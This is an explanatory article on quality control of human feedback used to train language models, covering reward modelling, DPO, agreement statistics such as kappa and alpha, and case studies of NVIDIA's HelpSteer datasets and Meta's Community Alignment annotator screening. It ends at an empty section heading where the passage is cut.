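# Quality control of human feedback for AI training: agreement among evaluators and automated bias detection

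## How human judgments become a reward signal, and how agreement is measured

Quality control of human feedback means checking the human judgments that AI developers use to train language models. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or truthfully. To add that tendency, developers ask people to compare the model's responses and mark the better one. These people, paid or unpaid, are called annotators; the term "evaluators" also includes models that judge responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard family of methods for training on these judgments. It adjusts the language model to produce more responses like the ones annotators chose.

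Errors in human judgments carry over into training. Some are label noise, which is random and shrinks when developers average several independent judgments. Others are systematic bias, such as a shared preference for long or flattering answers, which averaging does not reduce. Developers can look for errors by comparing annotators with one another, or with themselves on a second occasion, and by running algorithms over the data to find labels that look wrong or skewed. Every such check detects some errors and misses others, and a few checks introduce new ones. Understanding which errors a check detects, misses or introduces requires knowing how a judgment becomes a training signal.

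### One comparison, followed through training

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on responses from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

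The annotator chose well, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But the label holds only one bit of information, so it can't show whether the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it was more hedged. Separating these possibilities requires many other pairs, including some with short correct answers and long wrong ones.

The next step is a reward model, a model that developers train on preference pairs to give each response a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

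P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The predicted probability that response A beats response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The gap r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to B's. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

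Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. When the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. For the South African pair, the inputs would include the differences in correctness, length and hedging. Each difference gets the weight that best predicts the choices across the dataset.

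The classic example of the whole procedure is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. It then split each ranking into all its pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. This produces many comparisons from each ranking, but their errors are correlated, since a labeler who misplaces one response in a ranking of nine can corrupt up to eight pairs.

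Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to write higher-scoring responses. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the language model can drift into kinds of text that no annotator judged, where the scores are unreliable.

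People play no further part at this stage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Its dataset held about 65,000 human comparisons, but its reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, each with one summary and one score. Training therefore applies any bias in the comparisons many more times than annotators expressed it.

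### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective just described, reward minus a penalty for drift. Its best possible solution has a known form:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, π\*(y) is the probability after ideal training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The constant is awkward to calculate, because it sums over every possible response. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and so have the same Z, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between their scores, Z cancels. What is left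 expresses the annotator's choice purely in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and training minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Training increases the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured as a ratio to the starting model's. These ratios replace the score.

DPO simplifies training considerably, but it relies on the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it offers no protection against bad labels. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair affects the model's update in proportion to how wrongly the model currently orders it. If the model already favours the better response by a gap of 2, a correct label on that pair has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, while a flipped label has a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, about seven times as much. Ordinary reward-model training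 uses the same logistic loss and has the same property.

### Percentages, kappa and alpha

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label, most simply expressed as a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), which they call quite high for such a complex task. But two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time, so the baseline for two-way choices is effectively 50%.

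Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. If InstructGPT's labelers chose the first and second responses equally often, which is reasonable to assume when the display order is random, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45. Under a common rule of thumb from 1977, values between 0.4 and 0.6 are considered "moderate".

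Correcting for chance matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a forerunner of the Reddit project, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers on 46% of summarization items, where random guessing would have produced 25% agreement. Taking 25% as chance, kappa is 0.28. This is still below InstructGPT, but the gap is smaller than the raw figures of 46% and 72.6% suggest.

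Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates. Scale, a company that sells human labels, gives an example in which two reviewers judge 50 papers. Both accept 15, both reject 20, and they disagree on the other 15, so they agree on 70%. Chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is about 0.41. If ten of the joint acceptances become joint rejections, the reviewers still agree on 70%, but chance agreement rises to about 0.62 and kappa falls to 0.22.

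In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations, but the overall kappa was only 0.067 because nearly everything fell into the class "correct". Two people who labeled almost every item "correct" without reading it would have reached a similar percentage. The kappa is low because the data contained too few incorrect items on which the experts could show skill, so it does not imply that they were careless.

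Many annotation tasks use a graded scale, and there an exact match is too strict a test. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With quadratic kappa on a three-level scale, a disagreement of one level counts a quarter as much as a disagreement of two. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights questions, used the levels aligned, partially aligned and misaligned. Its two annotators gave the same level to 81.9% of 270 answers, with a quadratic kappa of 0.801. The sample was designed so that at least a third of the cases were misaligned, which keeps one label from dominating.

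Quadratic weighted kappa can be high on preference data even when annotators disagree about which response is better in a good many pairs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who teaches a course on these methods, notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale without a tie, and that almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. On that scale, 4 means that response A is slightly better and 5 means that B is, so two annotators who choose these points produce opposite training labels. Because the points are adjacent, quadratic kappa gives this disagreement only 1/49 of the maximum penalty. Annotators who choose 1 and 4 receive nine times that penalty, although their training labels are identical.

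Cohen's kappa also needs two annotators who have labelled the same items. Preference datasets often have dozens or hundreds of annotators who each saw a small part of the data, so researchers use Krippendorff's alpha instead. Alpha compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled across items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean more disagreement than chance would produce. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced labels because it tolerates missing entries and annotators who contribute unequally. For ordered labels, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends weighted versions of alpha. Like kappa, alpha drops when one label dominates.

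All of these statistics require at least two labels per item. Because of cost, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were labelled by only one contractor each. The 72.6% agreement rate measures how often labellers agree in general, and it can't be used to identify the pairs on which a second person would have disagreed.

### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose that a share p of careful annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that slips then flip a share e of all labels, regardless of which response is better. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

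(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

With p at 80% and e at 20%, A wins 68% of the labels, so its margin over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18. The response that most evaluators prefer still wins most of the labels as long as slips reverse fewer than half of them.

The gap between the two reward scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly but understates how much better A is. If the penalty for drift is unchanged, the language model then moves less far toward A than it should. If slips flip 20% of labels, even a response that every careful annotator would choose wins only 80% of the time, so the reward model cannot distinguish an overwhelming preference from a strong one. At that error rate, a developer also needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to determine with the same confidence which of two nearly equal responses is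 better.

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the labels annotators had given with low confidence made the reward model worse. Excluding the workers with the poorest agreement rates did not help either. The reason may be that noisy labels still tend to favor the better output.

Having more annotators per item helps when their errors are independent. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

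The Reddit project allows a rough check of this arithmetic. Its labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If labelers and researchers all made independent errors at the same rate, each was right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three labelers would be right about 92% of the time. That majority should then match a researcher on about 78% of items. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%, which is close, though the project's agreement rates have error margins of a few points. "Right" here means only the answer that labelers and researchers both tend toward, so the numbers would be the same if they all tended toward the wrong answer.

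### What shared bias does to the reward

Systematic bias needs one more term in the score. Let the gap that governs annotators' choices be

r(A) − r(B) = (difference in quality) + 0.005 × (difference in words)

so that 100 extra words add 0.5 to the log-odds. The figure is an illustration, and measuring the biases of actual reward models takes experiments built for the purpose. When two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, the longer one wins with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. If the longer answer is worse by 0.5, the two tie.

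Collecting more labels from annotators with this leaning makes the estimate more precise, but it settles on 62% instead of the correct 50%. A majority vote increases the error, because it amplifies the leaning in the same way that it amplifies accuracy.

| Annotators voting | Majority is correct (each independently right 80% of the time) | Majority picks the longer of two equally good answers (each leaning 62% toward it) |
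|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 72.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 77.9% |

Agreement statistics do not reveal a bias that annotators share. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer agree 100% of the time and have a kappa of 1. A developer who checked only agreement would conclude that the data was excellent. If most annotators favored longer answers and the developer dismissed those who disagreed with the majority, the annotators who judged on quality would be dismissed first.

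Training then amplifies a mild preference into a strong one. If a language model starts out writing the short and long versions of an equally good answer equally often, then according to the formula for the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of the long version by exp(0.5/β). Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs, which makes the factor exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training need not reach the ideal solution, but annotators who preferred the long version by 62 to 38 can produce a model that hardly ever writes the short one. DPO is based on the same formula, so the same amplification applies even though it has no separate reward model.

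The Reddit project shows a modest length effect. To limit this effect, the researchers used only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces) long, but their models still learned to write longer summaries. After they controlled for length, people's preference for the trained models over human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, and the larger model still won about 65% of comparisons. Part of the effect may not be bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Whether a preference for length is an error depends on what the developer wants from a summary, so it cannot be determined from the labels alone.

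Comparing labelers' judgments with those of someone who does not share their bias exposes it. In the 2019 forerunner, the hired labelers liked summaries that copied sentences straight from the source, and the resulting model copied heavily. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers did not rate such summaries highly. Even perfect agreement among the labelers would not have revealed this difference. For the new project, the researchers trained labelers against their own judgments, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored labeler-researcher agreement throughout, which reached 77% on one subset of comparisons. To guard against drifting standards, they also included the same kind of comparison in most batches and checked whether the win rate changed. These measures replace the labelers' biases with those of the researchers.

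Instructions can also introduce bias. InstructGPT tended to hedge, sometimes offering several possible answers to a question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility. If so, the labelers helped cause the hedging by following their instructions, and following them more consistently would have raised their measured agreement.

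### Mistakes, values and ambiguous tasks

Annotators often disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose annotators agree on 68% of comparisons in each of two situations. In the first, the better response is obvious to anyone who reads carefully, but each annotator mistakenly picks the other one 20% of the time. In the second, nobody makes a mistake, but 80% of annotators hold values that favour A and 20% hold values that favour B. In both cases, two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the reward model receives the same mix of labels. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to ask the same annotators again, because those who had made a mistake would often change their answer, while those with settled values would repeat it.

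Collecting more labels corrects for annotators' mistakes, but when annotators disagree because their values differ, it only gives a more exact estimate of the majority's preference. The single score then favors the majority's preference over the minority's on every prompt of that kind. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, they note, one may want the members of that group to count for more. Liu and colleagues describe models that assign each annotator a reliability parameter. These models carry a related risk, since a person with unusual values can look exactly like a careless one.

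An ambiguous task can make careful labelers disagree. InstructGPT's labelers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted, so two of them could guess differently and reach different judgments without either making a mistake. The developers told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which keeps arbitrary labels out of the data but leaves the reward model with few examples of how to handle an unclear request. In the Reddit project, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguous wording that someone who had already read the post would have missed.

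Agreement between researchers in the Reddit project ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion would not usually resolve deep differences in values, so most of the disagreement probably came from mistakes, different readings of the task and near-ties. But these were colleagues judging summaries of Reddit posts by criteria they had written themselves, and some may have deferred to a more confident colleague.

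## HelpSteer: several annotators for every response

NVIDIA began its HelpSteer series of open datasets with one annotator per item, as OpenAI had done for most of its InstructGPT comparisons. Over the next two years it moved to three to five annotators per item and discarded the judgments that differed most from the rest. Discarding these judgments removes many careless ratings, but it also raises measured agreement even when the annotators are no better.

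### One annotator per response

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, worried that models trained on preferences alone would learn to favor long answers even when they weren't helpful. They therefore had annotators rate each response separately, from 0 to 4, on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An NVIDIA model wrote the responses, four for each of about 10,000 prompts. When responses are rated separately, the workload grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas comparing every pair makes it grow with the square of that number.

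Scale AI supplied about 200 annotators based in the United States. They had to pass an English assessment and then a training course, which ended with a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people at Scale AI then reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA did its own checks before settling on 37,120 rated responses.

Screening and review can catch plainly wrong ratings and people who misunderstand the guidelines. They don't measure agreement, because a reviewer who leaves an existing rating unchanged has not given an independent second rating.

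### The procedure for HelpSteer2

Early trials persuaded NVIDIA that agreement among annotators was crucial for training. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, reason that noisy ratings confuse a model about what earns a higher score. They cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two and had each annotator rate both in succession, so that a much better response would get a much higher score. The number of annotators rose to about 1,000. The procedure then ran as follows:

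1. Three annotators rated each response.
2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it.
3. Only the ratings of the three annotators most in agreement stayed in the data.
4. At least two people at Scale AI reviewed each annotation, in addition to automated checks.
5. Scale AI removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others.
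6. NVIDIA dropped a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2. This removed about 10% of the samples.

The average response had 3.41 annotators. If each had either three or five, about one response in five needed the extra two.

NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations in total. Keeping three ratings out of an average of 3.41 and then dropping 10% of the samples would exclude only about a fifth. Most of the other exclusions presumably came from the reviews and the removal of annotators, which had less explicit criteria. The final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

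Wang and colleagues report quadratic weighted kappa for each attribute at three points:

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements (steps 1–5) | After the final filter (step 6) | Rise from the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.011 |
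| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.012 |

The rise in kappa from 0.465 to 0.706 has two causes, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. During collection, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines on awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear, which can make annotators agree more. Over the same period they also discarded ratings that disagreed with the others, which raises kappa even if no annotator's judgment improves.

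The last column isolates the effect of discarding samples. The final filter was based only on helpfulness, and kappa for helpfulness rose by 0.085. It rose almost as much for correctness, which has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness. For complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness, it rose by about 0.01. The annotators and their ratings were the same before and after the filter, so the increases for helpfulness and correctness come from which samples remained.

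Kappa is much lower for coherence than for helpfulness throughout, mostly because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. When ratings cluster this tightly, annotators would often agree by chance, so even modest disagreements produce a low kappa. A rough calculation from the published kappas and standard deviations suggests that, measured in points on the scale, annotators disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness.

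Wang and colleagues say they preferred Cohen's kappa because about 1,000 people rated small batches that seldom overlapped. This is a little odd, since that would normally be a reason to use Krippendorff's alpha. They presumably pooled pairs of ratings as if the same two people had supplied them all.

### Agreement from coin flips

Suppose five annotators answer yes/no questions by flipping coins. At least three of the five answers to each question must match. If a developer keeps only three matching answers per question, agreement will be 100% and kappa will be 1, even though the answers contain no information.

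On a graded scale the effect is weaker but still large. Suppose that annotators choose scores from 0 to 4 at random, with every score equally likely. Their true agreement is at chance level, so kappa should be 0. Working through all the possible combinations of scores gives these values instead:

| Which random ratings the developer keeps | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All three of three ratings | 0 |
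| Three ratings, dropping the response if they differ by more than 2 | 0.50 |
| Three ratings, adding two more if they differ by more than 2 and keeping the closest three | 0.67 |
| The closest three of five ratings | 0.82 |

The third rule applies steps 1 to 3 of HelpSteer2 to a single response's helpfulness score. Even when the ratings are pure noise, it produces a kappa of 0.67, which is "substantial" by the usual rule of thumb.

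The final filter offers little protection against this. When five people score a response from 0 to 4, the lowest and highest scores differ by at most 4, so the middle score is within 2 points of one of them. The closest three scores therefore never differ by more than 2. Step 6 can remove a response only if it has fewer than five usable ratings, or if NVIDIA chose the three annotators using more than that one set of scores.

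HelpSteer2's annotators were not guessing. Their kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, and only about a fifth of the responses needed extra annotators, compared with 48% if the scores had been random. But after this kind of selection, random scores would no longer give a kappa of zero, so a developer can't interpret 0.706 or 0.791 on the usual scale, where zero means chance agreement.

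The clearest evidence comes from a companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). It contains the preferences that annotators gave between pairs of responses while rating them for HelpSteer2. The scale ran from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Kappa was 0.489 across all the raw preferences. Keeping the three closest preferences for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even these differed by more than 2, raised it to 0.843. Then dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

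Removing outlier annotations raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 without anyone retraining the annotators or rewriting the guidelines. Wang and colleagues conclude that "weeding out outlier annotations is an effective way to improve agreement", but the improvement applies only to the annotations that remain. If the same annotators judged a new batch of pairs, the best forecast of their agreement would be 0.489.

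The same caution applies to the largest dataset in the series. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected preferences on 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Each pair had three to five annotators, and the team again kept the closest three preferences and dropped pairs where these differed by more than 2. The paper reports a kappa of 0.890 after this filtering but none for the raw data. It compares this with 0.878 for the previous dataset, but that figure excludes near-ties and the new one includes them, so 0.843 is the fairer comparison. Some of the improvement may well be real, since the new project recruited specialists for technical subjects and required fluency for other languages, but it is impossible to tell how much without the raw agreement.

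### How selection changes the reward

Dropping an outlier works well when it is a mistake. If four annotators give a response 3 or 4 and a fifth gives it 0 after misreading the prompt, the average is better without the 0.

Keeping only the closest three scores works less well when annotators are divided. Suppose the first three scores for a response are 4, 3 and 0. The spread exceeds 2, so two more people rate it. If they give 4 and 0, the closest three scores are 4, 4 and 3, and the response enters the data with an average of 3.67. If they both give 0, the closest three are all 0, and so is the average. Averaging all five scores would have given 2.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, both of which reflect the disagreement. Selection instead makes the response look either excellent or useless, depending on which two people happened to rate it last.

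Random errors shrink the gap between two reward scores, but selecting votes that agree can exaggerate it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair on which careful annotators split 60 to 40 should have a score gap of about 0.4. If the developer keeps only three votes that agree, the label doesn't show the split, and training pushes the scores further apart.

Filtering by spread can also miss disagreement about which response is better. On the preference scale, −1 means the first response is slightly better and 1 means the second is. These scores are only 2 points apart, so preferences of −1, −1 and 1 pass the filter. NVIDIA handled these cases separately, by leaving pairs with an average near zero out of reward-model training. The resulting model is trained on few examples of responses that people find nearly equal.

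Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the HelpSteer2 paper that annotators can differ because of subjectivity, individual preference, or misunderstanding, and say they set the threshold at 2 points as a compromise. Other researchers have since examined what caused the disagreements that such filters discard, and some have tried weighting HelpSteer2's annotators by estimated reliability instead of dropping their ratings. Step 5 can likewise remove people with unusual values along with careless ones.

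### What the reward models gained

NVIDIA tested its datasets by training the same base model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, on each. These reward models learned to predict the five attribute ratings directly, without the Bradley–Terry model, and a weighted sum of the predictions gave a single score. NVIDIA evaluated them on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher, and guessing would get 50%.

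| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |

A gain of almost 23 points, from a dataset with fewer rated responses, suggests that the new data was much better for training. It does not show that the additional annotators caused the gain, because almost everything else changed too. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks such as summarizing or extracting information from a document, and one model wrote all the responses. HelpSteer2 took most of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Its responses came from human writers, an outside model and several generations of NVIDIA models, and were three times as long on average. Its annotators had clearer guidelines and saw both responses to a prompt.

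Cleaner labels alone also don't easily explain the results across categories. On Chat, which pairs a good response with a bad one, the older dataset did slightly better. Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one, and careful rating of stronger responses could plausibly help there. But the largest gains came in Safety and in Reasoning, which covers math and code. HelpSteer2 did not focus on either category, and NVIDIA had even filtered out prompts containing code. Wang and colleagues call these results unexpected and suggest that judging helpfulness and factual accuracy carries over to other tasks. They also searched for the attribute weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, so the 88.8% is probably somewhat optimistic.

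HelpSteer2 differs from HelpSteer in its prompts, responses, number of ratings per response and filtering, so comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of quality control. To measure that effect, a developer would have to use the same prompts and responses to train three reward models, one on a single rating per response, one on the average of all ratings, and one on the filtered ratings.

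By 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using RewardBench for its newest models. Wang and colleagues explain in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that the leading reward models already scored above 95%, which left little room to measure progress. In the benchmark's math problems, a reward model could also pick the better response from formatting alone, because that response put its answer in a box while the worse one put it under an "Answer" heading. And GPT-4 had decided which response was better for some Chat-Hard prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. These flaws make the size of HelpSteer2's gain harder to interpret, particularly for Reasoning, though they don't show that the gain was spurious.

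### Checking for position and comparing vendors

Annotators may favor the response that appears first or the one they read last. NVIDIA checked for this bias by averaging the preferences, scored from −3 to 3, over the whole dataset. Without such a bias, the average should be close to zero if the stronger response is equally likely to be in either position.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators may have been swayed by what they read last. The overall percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations. Showing the same pair in both orders to different people would, because only a position bias would still favor the second response after the order was swapped.

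The average for HelpSteer3-Preference was −0.003, which Wang and colleagues describe as low position bias. It is this close to zero partly because opposite leanings cancel out. Preferences leaned slightly toward the second response in the general, science and multilingual pairs (0.030, 0.023 and 0.042), but toward the first in the coding pairs (−0.128). With 8,857 coding pairs, −0.128 is about six standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still small compared with the standard deviation of preferences, which is nearly 2, and would do little damage to a reward model.

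The distribution of preferences showed a larger difference between the two companies that supplied the annotators. Scale AI's annotators handled the general, science and coding pairs, and most often said that one response was plainly "better". Annotators from Translated, a language-services company, handled the multilingual pairs, and their overall preferences clustered around zero.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make strong judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and responses to easier prompts differ less. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference also cluster around zero, even though Scale AI supplied the annotators. Preferences for the coding prompts do not cluster around zero, even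 though those prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. To settle the matter, annotators from both companies would need to judge some of the same pairs.

Preferences in the multilingual pairs were less spread out, which by itself lowers kappa, as it did for coherence. These pairs have the lowest kappa, 0.857 against 0.896 for the general ones, but this does not necessarily mean the annotation was worse. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the typical gap between two retained annotators at about one point in both groups.

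### A preference for length that survived the filtering

The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference told annotators that length should usually not directly influence their choice, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter response if two seemed tied. The preferred responses were still longer, by 3.6% in multilingual pairs, 8.7% in general, 10.6% in science and 19.4% in coding. Some of this difference is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, and the coding guidelines asked annotators to check for sufficient comments.

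The reward models learned the preference and applied it even when it led to the wrong choice. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that replaced RewardBench, pairs a correct response with a version containing an inserted error, and varies the length and formatting of both. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English-language groups. It picked the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% when the incorrect one was longer. The accuracy of a reward model trained on the multilingual pairs fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

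The coding annotators had to have worked in software engineering, but this expertise did not prevent a bias toward length and formatting. A reward model trained only on their preferences scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's easy items, where the better response is longer or more heavily formatted, and 52.2% on the hard items, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted.

Reinforcement learning then enlarged the preference for longer answers far beyond what was in the labels. On MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, the starting model's answers averaged 1,828 characters. After training with the English reward model, they averaged 6,920. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, this model also explained the notation, listed software for playing the tune and gave tips on composing. After training with the multilingual reward model instead, answers averaged 1,830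 characters.

Wang and colleagues partly defend the longer answers. A beginner may welcome the explanations, other readers can skip them, and many of the general annotators may have been beginners in the subjects they judged. The scores on MT Bench, which GPT-4 Turbo assigns, rose from 8.29 to 9.24. But with the multilingual reward model they rose to 8.81 with no increase in length, so much of the improvement did not require longer answers.

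Filtering by agreement could not have removed this preference for longer responses, because annotators who share it are not outliers. Kappa did not reveal it either. It was between 0.894 and 0.897 in the three groups that produced the length-seeking reward model, and lowest in the group that produced the more resistant one. Comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses did reveal the preference, and this check works with only one annotator.

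## Community Alignment: screening annotators with and without an answer key

Meta's Community Alignment is a public dataset meant to record how people's preferences differ, so it needed checks that would catch careless annotators without removing unusual ones. Meta could not just drop the ratings that differed most from the rest, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, because that method assumes disagreement is mostly error.

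*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset and the survey that motivated it. The survey asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among chatbot responses that expressed different values, such as religious and secular ones. Their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they mostly wrote secular responses that emphasized self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Annotators can't record a preference for a religious response if all the responses on offer are secular, so Meta had a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, write several responses at once and instructed it to make them represent diverse values.

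During 2025, 3,603 annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing their favorite of four responses. A data-labeling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour. Their instructions were to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

### The checks and what they could catch

Every annotator began with ten training tasks, each a multi-turn conversation. Across the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the prompt asks for a school science essay, and the other three responses are a recipe, a joke and a passage about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. It also grouped annotators into queues of 500 from one country and language, and held back each queue until it had passed at least 85% of its attention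 tests.

During training, annotators also had to explain each choice in writing. Auditors rated a sample of these justifications as low, medium or high quality, and at least 85% had to be medium or high before a queue could move on. In the main phase, annotators justified 28% of their annotations. Meta removed those who repeatedly wrote poor justifications, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI tools to write them. In total, it removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks, equivalent to about a tenth of the 3,603.

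The attention tests worked better for judging a queue than an individual annotator. Each annotator had ten training tasks, so 9.4% comes to about one test per person. If Meta assigned the tests at random, about three-quarters of annotators saw fewer than two, and the two-failure rule could not remove them however carelessly they worked. A queue of 500 annotators would take about 470 tests, enough to measure its pass rate to within a few percentage points. But someone who picks at random among four responses still passes 25% of the time. If attentive annotators always pass, a queue could contain 20% guessers and still reach 85%.

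Justifications provide more information about each person. The median annotator made 67 comparisons and, at 28%, would have justified about 19 of them. A vague or irrelevant justification suggests that the annotator hasn't read the responses. A good one shows that the annotator can defend the choice but doesn't prove that they hold the preference, since a fluent writer could defend any of the four responses.

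Requiring written justifications as a check against careless work also narrowed the range of people who could take part. All annotators had to write them in English so that the vendor could audit every country, and the task instructions were in English too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may therefore not represent people in places where English is not spoken at all, and that the requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education. Auditing the justifications could not reveal this sampling bias.

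### How much a short test can tell

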